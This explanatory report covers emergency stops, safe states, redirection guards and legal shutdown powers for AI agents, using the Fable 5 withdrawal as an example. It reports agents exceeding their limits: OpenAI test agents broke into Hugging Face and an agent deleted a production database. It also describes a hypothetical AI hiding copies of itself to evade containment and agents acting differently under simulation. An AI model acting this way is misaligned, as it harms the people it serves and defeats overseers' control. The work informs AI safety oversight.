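If an operator cuts all the power to a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, the cooling pump and stirrer stop, but the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. The rising temperature speeds up the reaction, and the vessel may burst. The operator should normally shut off the supply of chemicals first, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, and only then switch off the rest. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel still gave off heat. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactor cores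 melted.

In a team of agents, the equivalent of the chemical supply is whatever creates new work, and the equivalent of cooling is whatever catches mistakes. Suppose one of the company's agents places orders, another pays invoices and a third looks for duplicate payments. The operator should stop the ordering agent first, then the paying agent, and keep the checking agent running until it has gone through the last payments. If all three stop at once, nobody looks at the payments that were already on their way. (If the paying agent is the one sending money to a fraudster, it has to go first.)

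Such a sequence can begin with throttling. NHIMG recommends limiting tool access before completely shutting down an agent that handles customers or regulated processes. If a customer service agent stops accepting new conversations, it will finish most of its open ones within an hour or so, and a full stop will then interrupt far fewer people.

### Safe states for a hospital and a power grid

The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state". In a safe state, the stopped system and whatever depends on it do no further harm, but *The Law of Stop* observes that such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state for a given system.

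The purchasing agent is in a safe state when no payments are waiting at the bank, every open order is in the accounts, and a person has the list of bills due this week. This state is safe only for a limited time, because the company can go a day without paying anyone but not a month.

An agent that runs a hospital rota is harder to stop safely. Suppose Ana asks to swap tonight's shift with Ben, and someone stops the agent after it has released Ana but before it has told Ben. The ward will be a nurse short tonight, and the rota may not show it. The hospital could prevent this by having the agent make both halves of a swap as a single change and publish only complete versions of the rota. After a stop, the last complete version stays in force, and a coordinator gets a list of unfilled shifts and the staff's phone numbers. This is safe while the coordinator can keep up with people calling in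 sick, which might be a few days.

On a power grid, whether an agent can safely just stop depends on its task. If it drafts next month's maintenance plan, a full stop is harmless. If it adjusts the output of batteries and power stations, its last instructions soon become wrong because demand keeps changing. A battery that holds 100 megawatt-hours and is set to supply 50 megawatts will be empty in two hours, whatever the grid needs by then. Stopping this kind of agent safely means handing control to a conventional controller, with a human operator watching it. The controller has to be running already so that it can take over within seconds.

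Other grid tasks are dangerous only halfway through. To move a district from one supply line to another without a blackout, an operator can connect the new line before disconnecting the old one. While both lines feed the district, a short circuit can draw more current than the equipment can safely interrupt. If the agent is stopped at that point, both lines stay connected for longer than intended. The designers therefore have to decide beforehand, for each step, whether a stop means undoing the transfer or completing it, and which separate system will do it.

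If nobody can describe a safe state for a task, that is a good reason not to give the task to an agent yet.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

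Anthropic received the US government's export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

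According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. *The Law of Stop* cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from everyone | Withdrawn from everyone |
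| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Government approves its return for some US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls end | Export controls end |
| 1 July | Returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Talks continue about access for more partners |

The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern, and the directive is unpublished, so most of what outsiders know about the reason comes from Anthropic. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

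Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers no special advantage. In the company's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

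Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government hasn't published evidence to check it against. The government may also have worried less about this bypass than about what else might get through, since the same safeguards blocked access to Mythos-level hacking ability. Even so, if much weaker models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger.

Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the model before withdrawing it. The order was meant for foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access for almost three weeks. Anthropic could switch off one model without affecting the others, but it couldn't switch that model off only for foreign nationals.

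Axios describes a product with finer switches, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. These wouldn't have helped here either, because an account doesn't reveal its user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such controls would make a repeat of this order less disruptive, but they would require checking the identity papers of an enormous number of people, and the next order might use a different characteristic.

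The order was also a poor match for the fault, because an American could use the technique as easily as anyone else. Anthropic's eventual fix was much more selective. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests, to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says this blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This would have been a better first response, but Anthropic needed about two weeks to develop it with the government. A rougher version, such as sending every request about software security to the older model, might have been ready within days.

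The repair also had side effects. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark, Apex Sway, than it had in June.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage, and that disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre. They advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, and to establish who controls that measure and how to reach them. They accept that a broad shutdown may be justified, for example when an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, though nobody suggested that anything had escaped on 12 June.

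A company can prepare before an emergency so that it can stop fewer agents when something goes wrong. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, quoted in IT Brew, advises dividing agents into small local groups, each with its own identity, so that the company can revoke each group's access separately. If the 21 agents that share a payment service were in three groups of seven, and the company could trace a fault only to one group, it would stop seven agents instead of all 21.

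### What takes over when the agent stops

When Fable became unavailable, Anthropic's customers could switch to one of the company's older models. That is the quickest fallback because the contract, the credentials and most of the software stay the same. But an older model may make more mistakes, and switching to it doesn't help if the supplier is offline.

A second supplier can help a company keep working if its AI vendor is forced offline. Gartner's *First Take* advises companies to build their systems so that business processes survive such an outage. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* recommends first listing which processes depend on which models. It adds that small companies are the most exposed because they often rely on the same few frontier models and have less money for alternatives.

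Two suppliers can still fail together. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do everything described in Amazon's report, a government applying the same standard might have withdrawn that model too. Switching models also doesn't fix problems outside the model. If a forged invoice in the inbox misled the purchasing agent, its replacement will read the same invoice and could be misled too.

The remaining fallback is to have people do the work. If a person needs six minutes for each of the purchasing agent's 60 daily payments and five minutes for each of its 140 emails, the work takes almost 18 hours a day, which is more than two full-time employees can do. A company that has moved its purchasing staff to other jobs can't find that many hours at an hour's notice. It needs a list that puts wages, rent and a few essential suppliers first, and someone who still knows how to use the bank's website.

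Few organisations seem to have practised any of this. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active agent. The figure covers only stopping agents, but a company that hasn't tested that probably hasn't tested how to do the agent's work without it. A simple test for the purchasing agent would be to suspend it one morning every quarter and count how many urgent bills the staff manage to pay by noon. The company should also test restarting the agent, because staff will have changed the accounts while it was suspended.

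### Redirecting an agent instead of stopping it

All this damage suggests that emergency stops should be used rarely. Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argued for this in a blog post in November 2026. "No one relies on the emergency brake as their main source of protection," he wrote, in a comparison with driving quoted in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*. He thinks AI systems should be engineered like cars, in which the ordinary brakes and steering provide nearly all the protection. He wants agents to have at most the permissions of the person operating them, and often far fewer, and wants developers to stress-test their controls. This view is sensible, though Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer it, since it sells AI services and Garman also called on companies to be bold in deploying AI, as Moore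 (2026) notes in *'Get the foundation right'*.

The security company Check Point has a more specific alternative to stopping, which it calls agentic steering. According to the Finnish technology site ETN, Check Point thinks software should automatically and immediately stop an agent that an attacker has hijacked. Much more often, in the company's view, an agent pursues its task too persistently and uses a forbidden tool or deletes files when it meets an obstacle. Stopping that agent would leave a software migration or a customer's request half finished. Check Point would instead compare each planned action with the original task, block the dangerous ones and offer a safe way to continue.

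*OSGuard* (2026) shows how such a system can work for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A guard model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action. It allows the action or blocks it as unsafe or unrelated to the task. If the guard blocks the action, the screen doesn't change, and the agent receives a short explanation and proposes something else. The purchasing agent, for example, might learn that it can't pay an unknown supplier but may ask the accountant to verify the supplier's details.

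In Check Point's experiments, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection. The experiments were done in a research setting and did not test a product.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports a similar comparison, using a guard that checks each action against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Without the guard, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions that changed something. None of the 1,702 actions the guard stopped went through. The agents completed 72.7 per cent of their tasks with no guard, 70.9 per cent when the guard explained each refusal, and 68.9 per cent when it only refused. Chance could account for the small drop with explanations but probably not for the larger one without them. The effect ranged from a gain of 4.4 percentage points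 to a loss of 6.5, depending on the model.

So an explanation seems to help a little, but most of the benefit comes from blocking one action rather than ending the whole task. A guard that blocks too much loses this advantage. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards for AI systems that act in physical settings, as robots do. With no guard, agents completed 64.8 per cent of safe tasks. A guard that wrongly blocked 3.4 per cent hardly changed that rate, but the most aggressive one cut it to 11.3 per cent. Check Point warns that people will look for ways around security that interrupts them too often.

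Agents also give up too easily after a refusal. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers examined 300 runs of a coding agent with a guard. In 55 of them, the agent didn't finish harmless work that it could have finished. The study identifies continuing safely after a block as the main remaining challenge.

### When prevention fails too

The speed at which agents can do damage is a strong argument for prevention. TechInformed's *AI kill switch misses the point* describes how an agent deleted the entire production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in nine seconds. No person could have stopped it in time. A rule that kept the agent away from the backups would have saved the company's data without any need for detection.

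But OpenAI also had preventive controls in July, and once its agents got around them, better permissions inside OpenAI were no use to Hugging Face. *The Law of Stop* argues that people should treat failure as normal in systems this complex and tightly connected, and so should prepare both the stop and a plan for what to do if it fails.

Redirection works least well on the agents that most need stopping, because an agent acting on a forged invoice can use the explanation for one refusal to word its next attempt better. Check Point would stop a hijacked agent immediately, but in the first few minutes an operator often can't tell a hijacked agent from an overeager one. A reasonable compromise is to redirect an agent after one or two refusals and stop it if the refusals continue, much as Claude Code's auto mode does after three in a row. An agent that tries to pay the invented supplier used as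 a tripwire should be stopped immediately, without redirection.

Wang and colleagues designed part of *MI9* on the principle that mistakenly halting legitimate work is often worse than occasionally missing a violation. That is probably true for an agent that pays small invoices, but it is false for one that can delete the only copy of a database, because a single missed violation may close the business.

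Garman's car still has an emergency brake, and in many countries inspectors test it regularly. The procedure for stopping an agent needs regular testing too. The better prevention works, the less often a company will have to stop an agent for real, and the more likely it is that the pending-step log has broken unnoticed or that the only person who knew the bank's website has left.

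## Who may order a stop, and who may lift it

A company that rehearses a stop every quarter can still hesitate in an emergency if nobody is sure they are allowed to order one. At least five people or organisations could have that power over the purchasing agent, and each sees only part of what is going wrong.

| Who | What they can see | What they often can't see | What they stand to lose by stopping |
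|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Alarms, logs and the agent's reasoning | Whether a payment makes business sense | Colleagues' goodwill, if the alarm is false |
| Operator's managers | Suppliers, bills and complaints | How the model works inside | Late payments and lost business |
| Model developer | Test results, and requests from all its customers | What any one payment is for | Revenue and reputation |
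| Cloud provider | Traffic and computing use | What the agent is trying to do | A customer, and perhaps others on the same machines |
| Regulator | Incident reports from many companies | Anything that is happening right now | Little money, but political credit if the stop was needless |

*The Law of Stop*, by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that the developer usually knows most about what a model can do but also has substantial financial, legal and reputational interests in keeping it running. An operator that rents a model can't inspect it, so it is less able to challenge the developer than an airline is to challenge the manufacturer of a suspect aircraft. Airlines employ their own maintenance engineers and keep their own flight data.

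The table also leaves out the people an agent harms. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and a supplier may be the first to spot a strange payment. Perez finds that AI laws give such outsiders almost no role in stopping a system. The purchasing agent's company could easily give suppliers a phone number to call to put payments to their own account on hold.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

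Suppose ten employees deal with the purchasing agent, and each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a given fault. If only one of them may restrict the agent, the company catches 20 per cent of faults. If any of them may, it catches about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8^10). Ten people will also raise more false alarms than one, so this wide authority should cover only restrictions that do little damage and are quick to undo.

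By the same arithmetic, letting more people restart an agent makes a mistaken restart more likely. Suppose each of the ten has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly believing that a faulty agent is safe. If any of them may restart it alone, the chance that someone does so is about 40 per cent. If two named people must both agree, it falls to 0.25 per cent. People who have read the same incident report tend to make the same mistakes, so the real difference is smaller, but a small group is still safer for resets.

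Giving everyone the authority to stop something doesn't mean anyone will use it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Employees are probably no more willing to stop an agent their boss paid for. The company should tell them that nobody will be blamed for a mistaken stop made in good faith, and keep that promise the first time someone makes one.

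More disruptive levels of restriction need more senior approval, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends for each step up its ladder of responses. In the purchasing agent's company, any employee could switch off payments, the on-call engineer could suspend the agent, and a lockdown that also cuts off other agents could require a director's approval. But the engineer should be able to suspend the agent without waiting for the director, because a suspension can keep the situation from getting worse while the company finds someone senior.

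### What has stopped harmful AI systems

Perez also studied who stops AI systems in practice, using about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read the reports on each incident and recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been possible. Where their answers differed, Perez applied rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

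In 972 of these, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, someone had a usable way to stop the system but didn't use it. In 506, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make someone else use it. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

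In the 80 per cent figure, Perez counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm. When a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the study records no stop because the collision was already over. The database also covers only things that went wrong, so it may miss faults that someone stopped quietly. It probably misses automatic cut-offs most often, because a cut-off that works within a second leaves little to report.

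The coding is uncertain too. The two models agreed in 80 per cent of incidents on what, if anything, stopped the system, but they would often have agreed by chance because most incidents involved no stop. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on this question and 0.32 on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which both models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

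The finding that authority was missing more often than technology depends heavily on Perez's rule that deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through online platforms count as legal gaps. Someone who thinks platforms can't reliably filter such content would count many of these cases as technical gaps instead.

For agents, the pattern reverses. In 30 of the study's 35 incidents where an agentic system lacked a possible stop, the missing element was technology. However, 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study offers very little evidence about agents like the one that pays invoices. It shows more reliably that people and institutions did most of the recorded stopping, so it is important to settle who has the authority to order a stop.

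### What the law requires now

Perez then examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement: two from China, two from South Korea, and one each from the European Union, Vietnam and California. Three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation. The others cover actions such as suspending a service or revoking a licence. None fully specifies how several companies should coordinate a stop, or when the system may run again.

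The count leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, so it omits powers to take driverless cars off the road. It also doesn't cover every country. But the gap it shows is large enough that a few missing laws would not close it.

In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but the law makes no one responsible for doing so. In an emergency, each agency might reasonably expect another to act. Vietnam's law is clearer about who must act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible state agencies can also require a suspension.

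The EU's AI Act makes private companies responsible for stopping a running system. Providers of high-risk systems must build in a stop button or something similar, and a company that uses such a system must suspend it if there is reason to think it is dangerous. No public authority may use the stop control. The company using the system must also inform the provider first and then the authorities, so a company with a stake in keeping the system running gets the first chance to respond.

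The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, has a separate power to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power could remove the purchasing agent's model from the whole European market, so it is far too broad for stopping one company's agent from making bad payments.

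### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the federal government order a stop. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The bill would not cover the company with the purchasing agent, but it might cover the supplier of that company's model.

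Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The bill's heading refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", but the graduated part is optional. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring companies to be able to throttle a system, disable one of its capabilities, or move its users to a backup or an earlier version. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says companies would have to be able to throttle their systems, but the bill's text doesn't guarantee this. If a company had not built a throttle, the Secretary might have to choose between suspending some of its users and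 shutting everyone out.

The Secretary could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred. There are four kinds:

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
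- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

Perez's criticism that the bill reacts to completed incidents instead of imminent harm is only partly fair, since three of the four kinds of incident require no damage. An agent caught hiding its actions from a monitor, for example, could be stopped before it hurt anyone. But the bill would not obviously have covered the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June, which its sponsors also cite, because researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, and a weakness that someone might exploit is not yet an incident.

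The ordered action must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or some other technical review.

A company that breaks the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it defies an emergency order. The larger penalty would ruin a small company, but a developer that earns $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day and might find paying cheaper than complying. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, which may be the more serious threat.

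The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense because a dangerous system could do a lot of damage in five days. But a mistaken order hurts everyone who depends on the system.

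The bill doesn't say how an order ends. Its appeals process suits a company that thinks the order was wrong from the start, but a company that accepts the order and repairs its model three months later has no procedure for asking to restart. The Secretary could presumably withdraw the order, but would have no deadline for deciding and no standard to apply.

### Would the bill have covered the July incident?

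The sponsors say the bill addresses the attack on Hugging Face, but it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would therefore exclude the attack.

Whether the break-in was a covered incident depends on where the test ended. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment. The agents' environment was no longer controlled once they reached the open internet, and Hugging Face's production servers had never been part of the test. On this reading, the break-in was covered, because the agents were pursuing a goal their developer hadn't intended.

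OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define and which needn't take place in a controlled environment. The agents were still working on test tasks when they broke in. A court could accept either argument. The bill could settle this with one extra sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

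The revenue rule creates a second problem, because the bill could be read as requiring the $500 million to come from the specific model at fault. It would then miss most new models, whose behaviour people understand least. One of the two models involved had not been released, so it had earned nothing, and even a new public model has no revenue from the previous calendar year. The drafters probably meant a company's revenue from all its large models, but the text is unclear.

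Even if the bill had covered the attack, an order would have come too late, because the break-in ended a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The requirement to have a working shutdown might have helped more if it had led OpenAI to build something like Control Room before the summer rather than after.

As of 26 November, the bill was with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill should then have a better chance, since Lieu is joining the Democratic leadership and his party won both chambers in the midterm elections, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But Democrats would still need Republican votes in both chambers to override a presidential veto, and President Trump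 has called warnings that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

### Other American proposals

The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development when the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). This power complements the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. It could apply before an incident and to a model still in development, but it requires a much more serious danger than that act does. In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its Republican sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

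WLRN also mentions the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two representatives announced in September. It would call for guidelines from the government's standards institute on how organisations should track their agents and monitor what they do. Such guidelines are closer to what the purchasing agent's owner needs than a power to shut down whole models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, has no stop provision, according to Perez. It is voluntary and recommends internal controls and outside audits.

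California may go further. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), asking state agencies and outside experts how to strengthen the state's AI laws, partly because agents had defeated their developers' security controls. One idea is a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The federal bill requires an audit only after an order, so a broken switch could go unnoticed until someone needed it.

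Newsom's order asked for recommendations by 16 November, which could lead to a special session of the legislature, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order doesn't itself require a kill switch. Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required one and told developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

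### Should a government have this power?

The main argument for letting a government order a stop is that a company may refuse to stop its own agents. The company bears the full cost of stopping, while much of the harm from continuing falls on other people. In July, only OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If it had known about the attack and let it continue, someone outside the company would have needed the authority to intervene.

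A second argument is that governments will stop AI systems anyway, using whatever laws they have. In June, the US government did so with export controls, and a rule meant for foreign nationals cut off everyone's access to Fable. A dedicated law could at least require a proportionate order and a quick appeal, and Anthropic itself had asked for a process set out in law.

Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence for government shutdown powers than it looks, because people can want companies to have an off switch without wanting the government to control it.

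The most serious objection is that a president could use the power politically, by threatening to shut down a company that had criticised the government or sparing one that had donated to it. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the current administration would decide when to use the power. The two officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president, so they are a weak check. A court is a better check, but a company could lose weeks of business before the court ruled.

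A critic quoted in Computer Weekly objects that nobody can stop an agent they haven't detected, and that a false alarm could take down something critical. The critic adds that criminals could steal the switch, hold it for ransom, or fake an order, and that an American order can't reach people who run openly available or foreign models on their own computers.

The last point limits what the power can achieve but isn't a reason to reject it, since many of the most capable agents run on models that a few companies control. The point about detection is a stronger objection, because regulators depend mostly on what companies tell them, and the bill allows 15 days for a report. An agent that takes 70 actions a second would take about 90 million in that time. A government order can therefore only be a backstop for incidents that last days or weeks, and companies still need their own breakers for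 faster ones.

A government power to order a stop seems worth having as a backstop, provided the law limits it more tightly than the present bill does. Perez proposes that each order should state its reasons, name the activity it stops, and expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. The order should also set the conditions for resuming and say who can certify that the company has met them.

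He would extend the power to cloud providers and others whose equipment an agent runs on. That would help if a developer couldn't find every copy of its model. In 2008, when the Conficker worm began spreading between computers, the companies fighting it had to rely on volunteers. One participant recalled that the group couldn't force members to do anything, because they would have quit.

### Removing the threat before lifting the restriction

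Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides the response to an incident into two steps. Containment stops the AI system from doing more damage, for example by cutting its network. Neutralisation removes the threat. He argues that nobody should relax containment before neutralisation is complete, because that puts everyone back where they were when the incident began. OpenAI made this mistake on a small scale when it restarted its tests on 7 July.

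After an accident, neutralisation can be as simple as switching off the channel through which agents were triggering one another. A hostile AI would be much harder to remove. In Gruetzemacher's hypothetical example, it hides pieces of itself on thousands of home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that the authorities are relaxing their restrictions, it reassembles the AI. The surest defence would be to keep some restrictions permanently or replace the affected equipment, though he doubts that anyone would do either except after a near-existential disaster.

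The rule is right in principle but hard to follow strictly, because nobody can prove that a threat is completely gone. Gruetzemacher himself accepts that recovery can begin while an AI is contained but not yet neutralised, although it will be harder. For instance, a hospital could get its electricity back while the data centres stay offline. In practice, people need a standard of evidence for each power they restore.

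### What to show before a reset

For an ordinary company, the standard could have three parts. First, staff should find the cause. If they think a forged invoice misled the purchasing agent, they can run one copy of the agent in simulation with the invoice and another without it. If repeated runs show that only the copy with the invoice makes the bad payment, the invoice is probably the cause. A merely plausible explanation is much weaker evidence, as OpenAI's responders discovered after 27 June.

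Second, they should remove the fault everywhere it has spread. The invoice may also be in the agent's saved memory, in a summary the agent passed to a sub-agent, or in another agent's inbox.

Third, they should copy the logs, memory and configuration before repairing anything, because the repair may overwrite them. These records have to come from somewhere the agent can't edit. The company also shouldn't rely on the agent's own account or on an analysis by the same model. Perez notes that Anthropic, in its safety policy, anticipates AI systems that do much of the work behind risk assessments and may also be able to obscure the evidence.

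If staff can't find the cause, the company can bring the agent back but permanently remove the power it misused. An agent that can no longer send payments is still useful if it prepares them for a person to send, and the unexplained fault can do much less harm.

### Coming back in stages

Gruetzemacher recommends that systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and stay there until people have verified that the threat is gone. The half-open state of a software breaker is a simple version of this. The US government used another version when it let some American organisations back onto Mythos before others. The purchasing agent's company could also bring the agent back in stages.

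| Stage | What the agent may do | What it takes to move on | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Process old invoices, including the ones from the day of the fault | No repeat of the fault | Engineer |
| Drafting | Read new invoices and prepare payments | Two days without a serious error | Engineer and accountant |
| Approval | Pay when a person agrees to each payment | 600 correct payments in a row | Engineer and accountant |
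| Small payments | Pay existing suppliers up to €500 without approval | Two weeks without a trip | Finance director and an engineer from another team |
| Normal work | Everything it could do before | | |

The figure of 600 payments is based on the chance of seeing no errors even if the fault remains. If a fault affects a share f of payments at random, the chance that n payments in a row are correct is (1 − f)^n. Suppose the fault affects one payment in 200. The chance of seeing no errors is then 74 per cent after one day, or 60 payments, and falls to 5 per cent after about 600 payments, or ten working days.

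A trial of this kind can't detect a fault that needs a particular trigger, such as another forged invoice, unless the company supplies that trigger during the simulation. An agent that recognises the simulation might also behave better in it, which is a good reason to keep checking its payments afterwards.

The people who sign off on lifting a restriction should understand both the fault and the damage it could do. At least one of them shouldn't be under pressure to get the agent running again, because an engineer whose project is late will tend to accept evidence that restarting is safe. One signature is enough when the restriction was triggered on a busy afternoon and no harm was done. If every reset needs a director's approval, staff will avoid using the low-level restrictions.

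### Resuming too soon, or never

A company can always run one more test. To decide whether it should, let q be the chance that the fault is still there now, and r the chance that it would remain after the extra checks and any repairs they lead to. L is the loss if the fault returns, and each of the d days of checking costs c in lost work. More checking is worthwhile when

(q − r) × L > c × d

Suppose it would cost a company €100,000 if the fault returned, and each day without the agent costs €2,000. If two days of checks would cut the risk of the fault returning from 20 to 5 per cent, they would save €15,000 on average and cost €4,000, so the company should wait. If two more days would cut the risk only from 5 to 4 per cent, they would save €1,000 on average and cost another €4,000, so the company should restart the agent after the first two days.

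The answer changes if the agent returns in stages. If a cap limits the possible loss to €5,000 at first, the first two days of checks save only €750, so the company can restart the agent immediately under the cap and do the checks while it works. Reduced powers therefore make a restart both safer and earlier, unless the fault could get around the cap.

The opposite danger is that nobody ever restarts the agent. Whoever approves the restart will be blamed if the fault returns, but nobody gets much blame for another week of delay. Meanwhile, staff find workarounds, such as sharing a password or setting up an unapproved agent, and these may be less safe than the original agent. A company can set a date by which someone must decide to restart the agent, restrict it permanently or retire it. A missed deadline should never restart the agent automatically.

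Government orders need a different default. Perez wants them to expire unless the government renews them, because an official who isn't harmed by a stop has little reason to end it. This seems to conflict with Gruetzemacher's rule, since an order could expire while the threat remains. The conflict mostly disappears if expiry only returns the decision to the company, which must then apply its own tests before restarting. If the company wants to resume regardless of the danger, the conflict remains, and the government should have to renew the order before it expires and give its evidence to a court.
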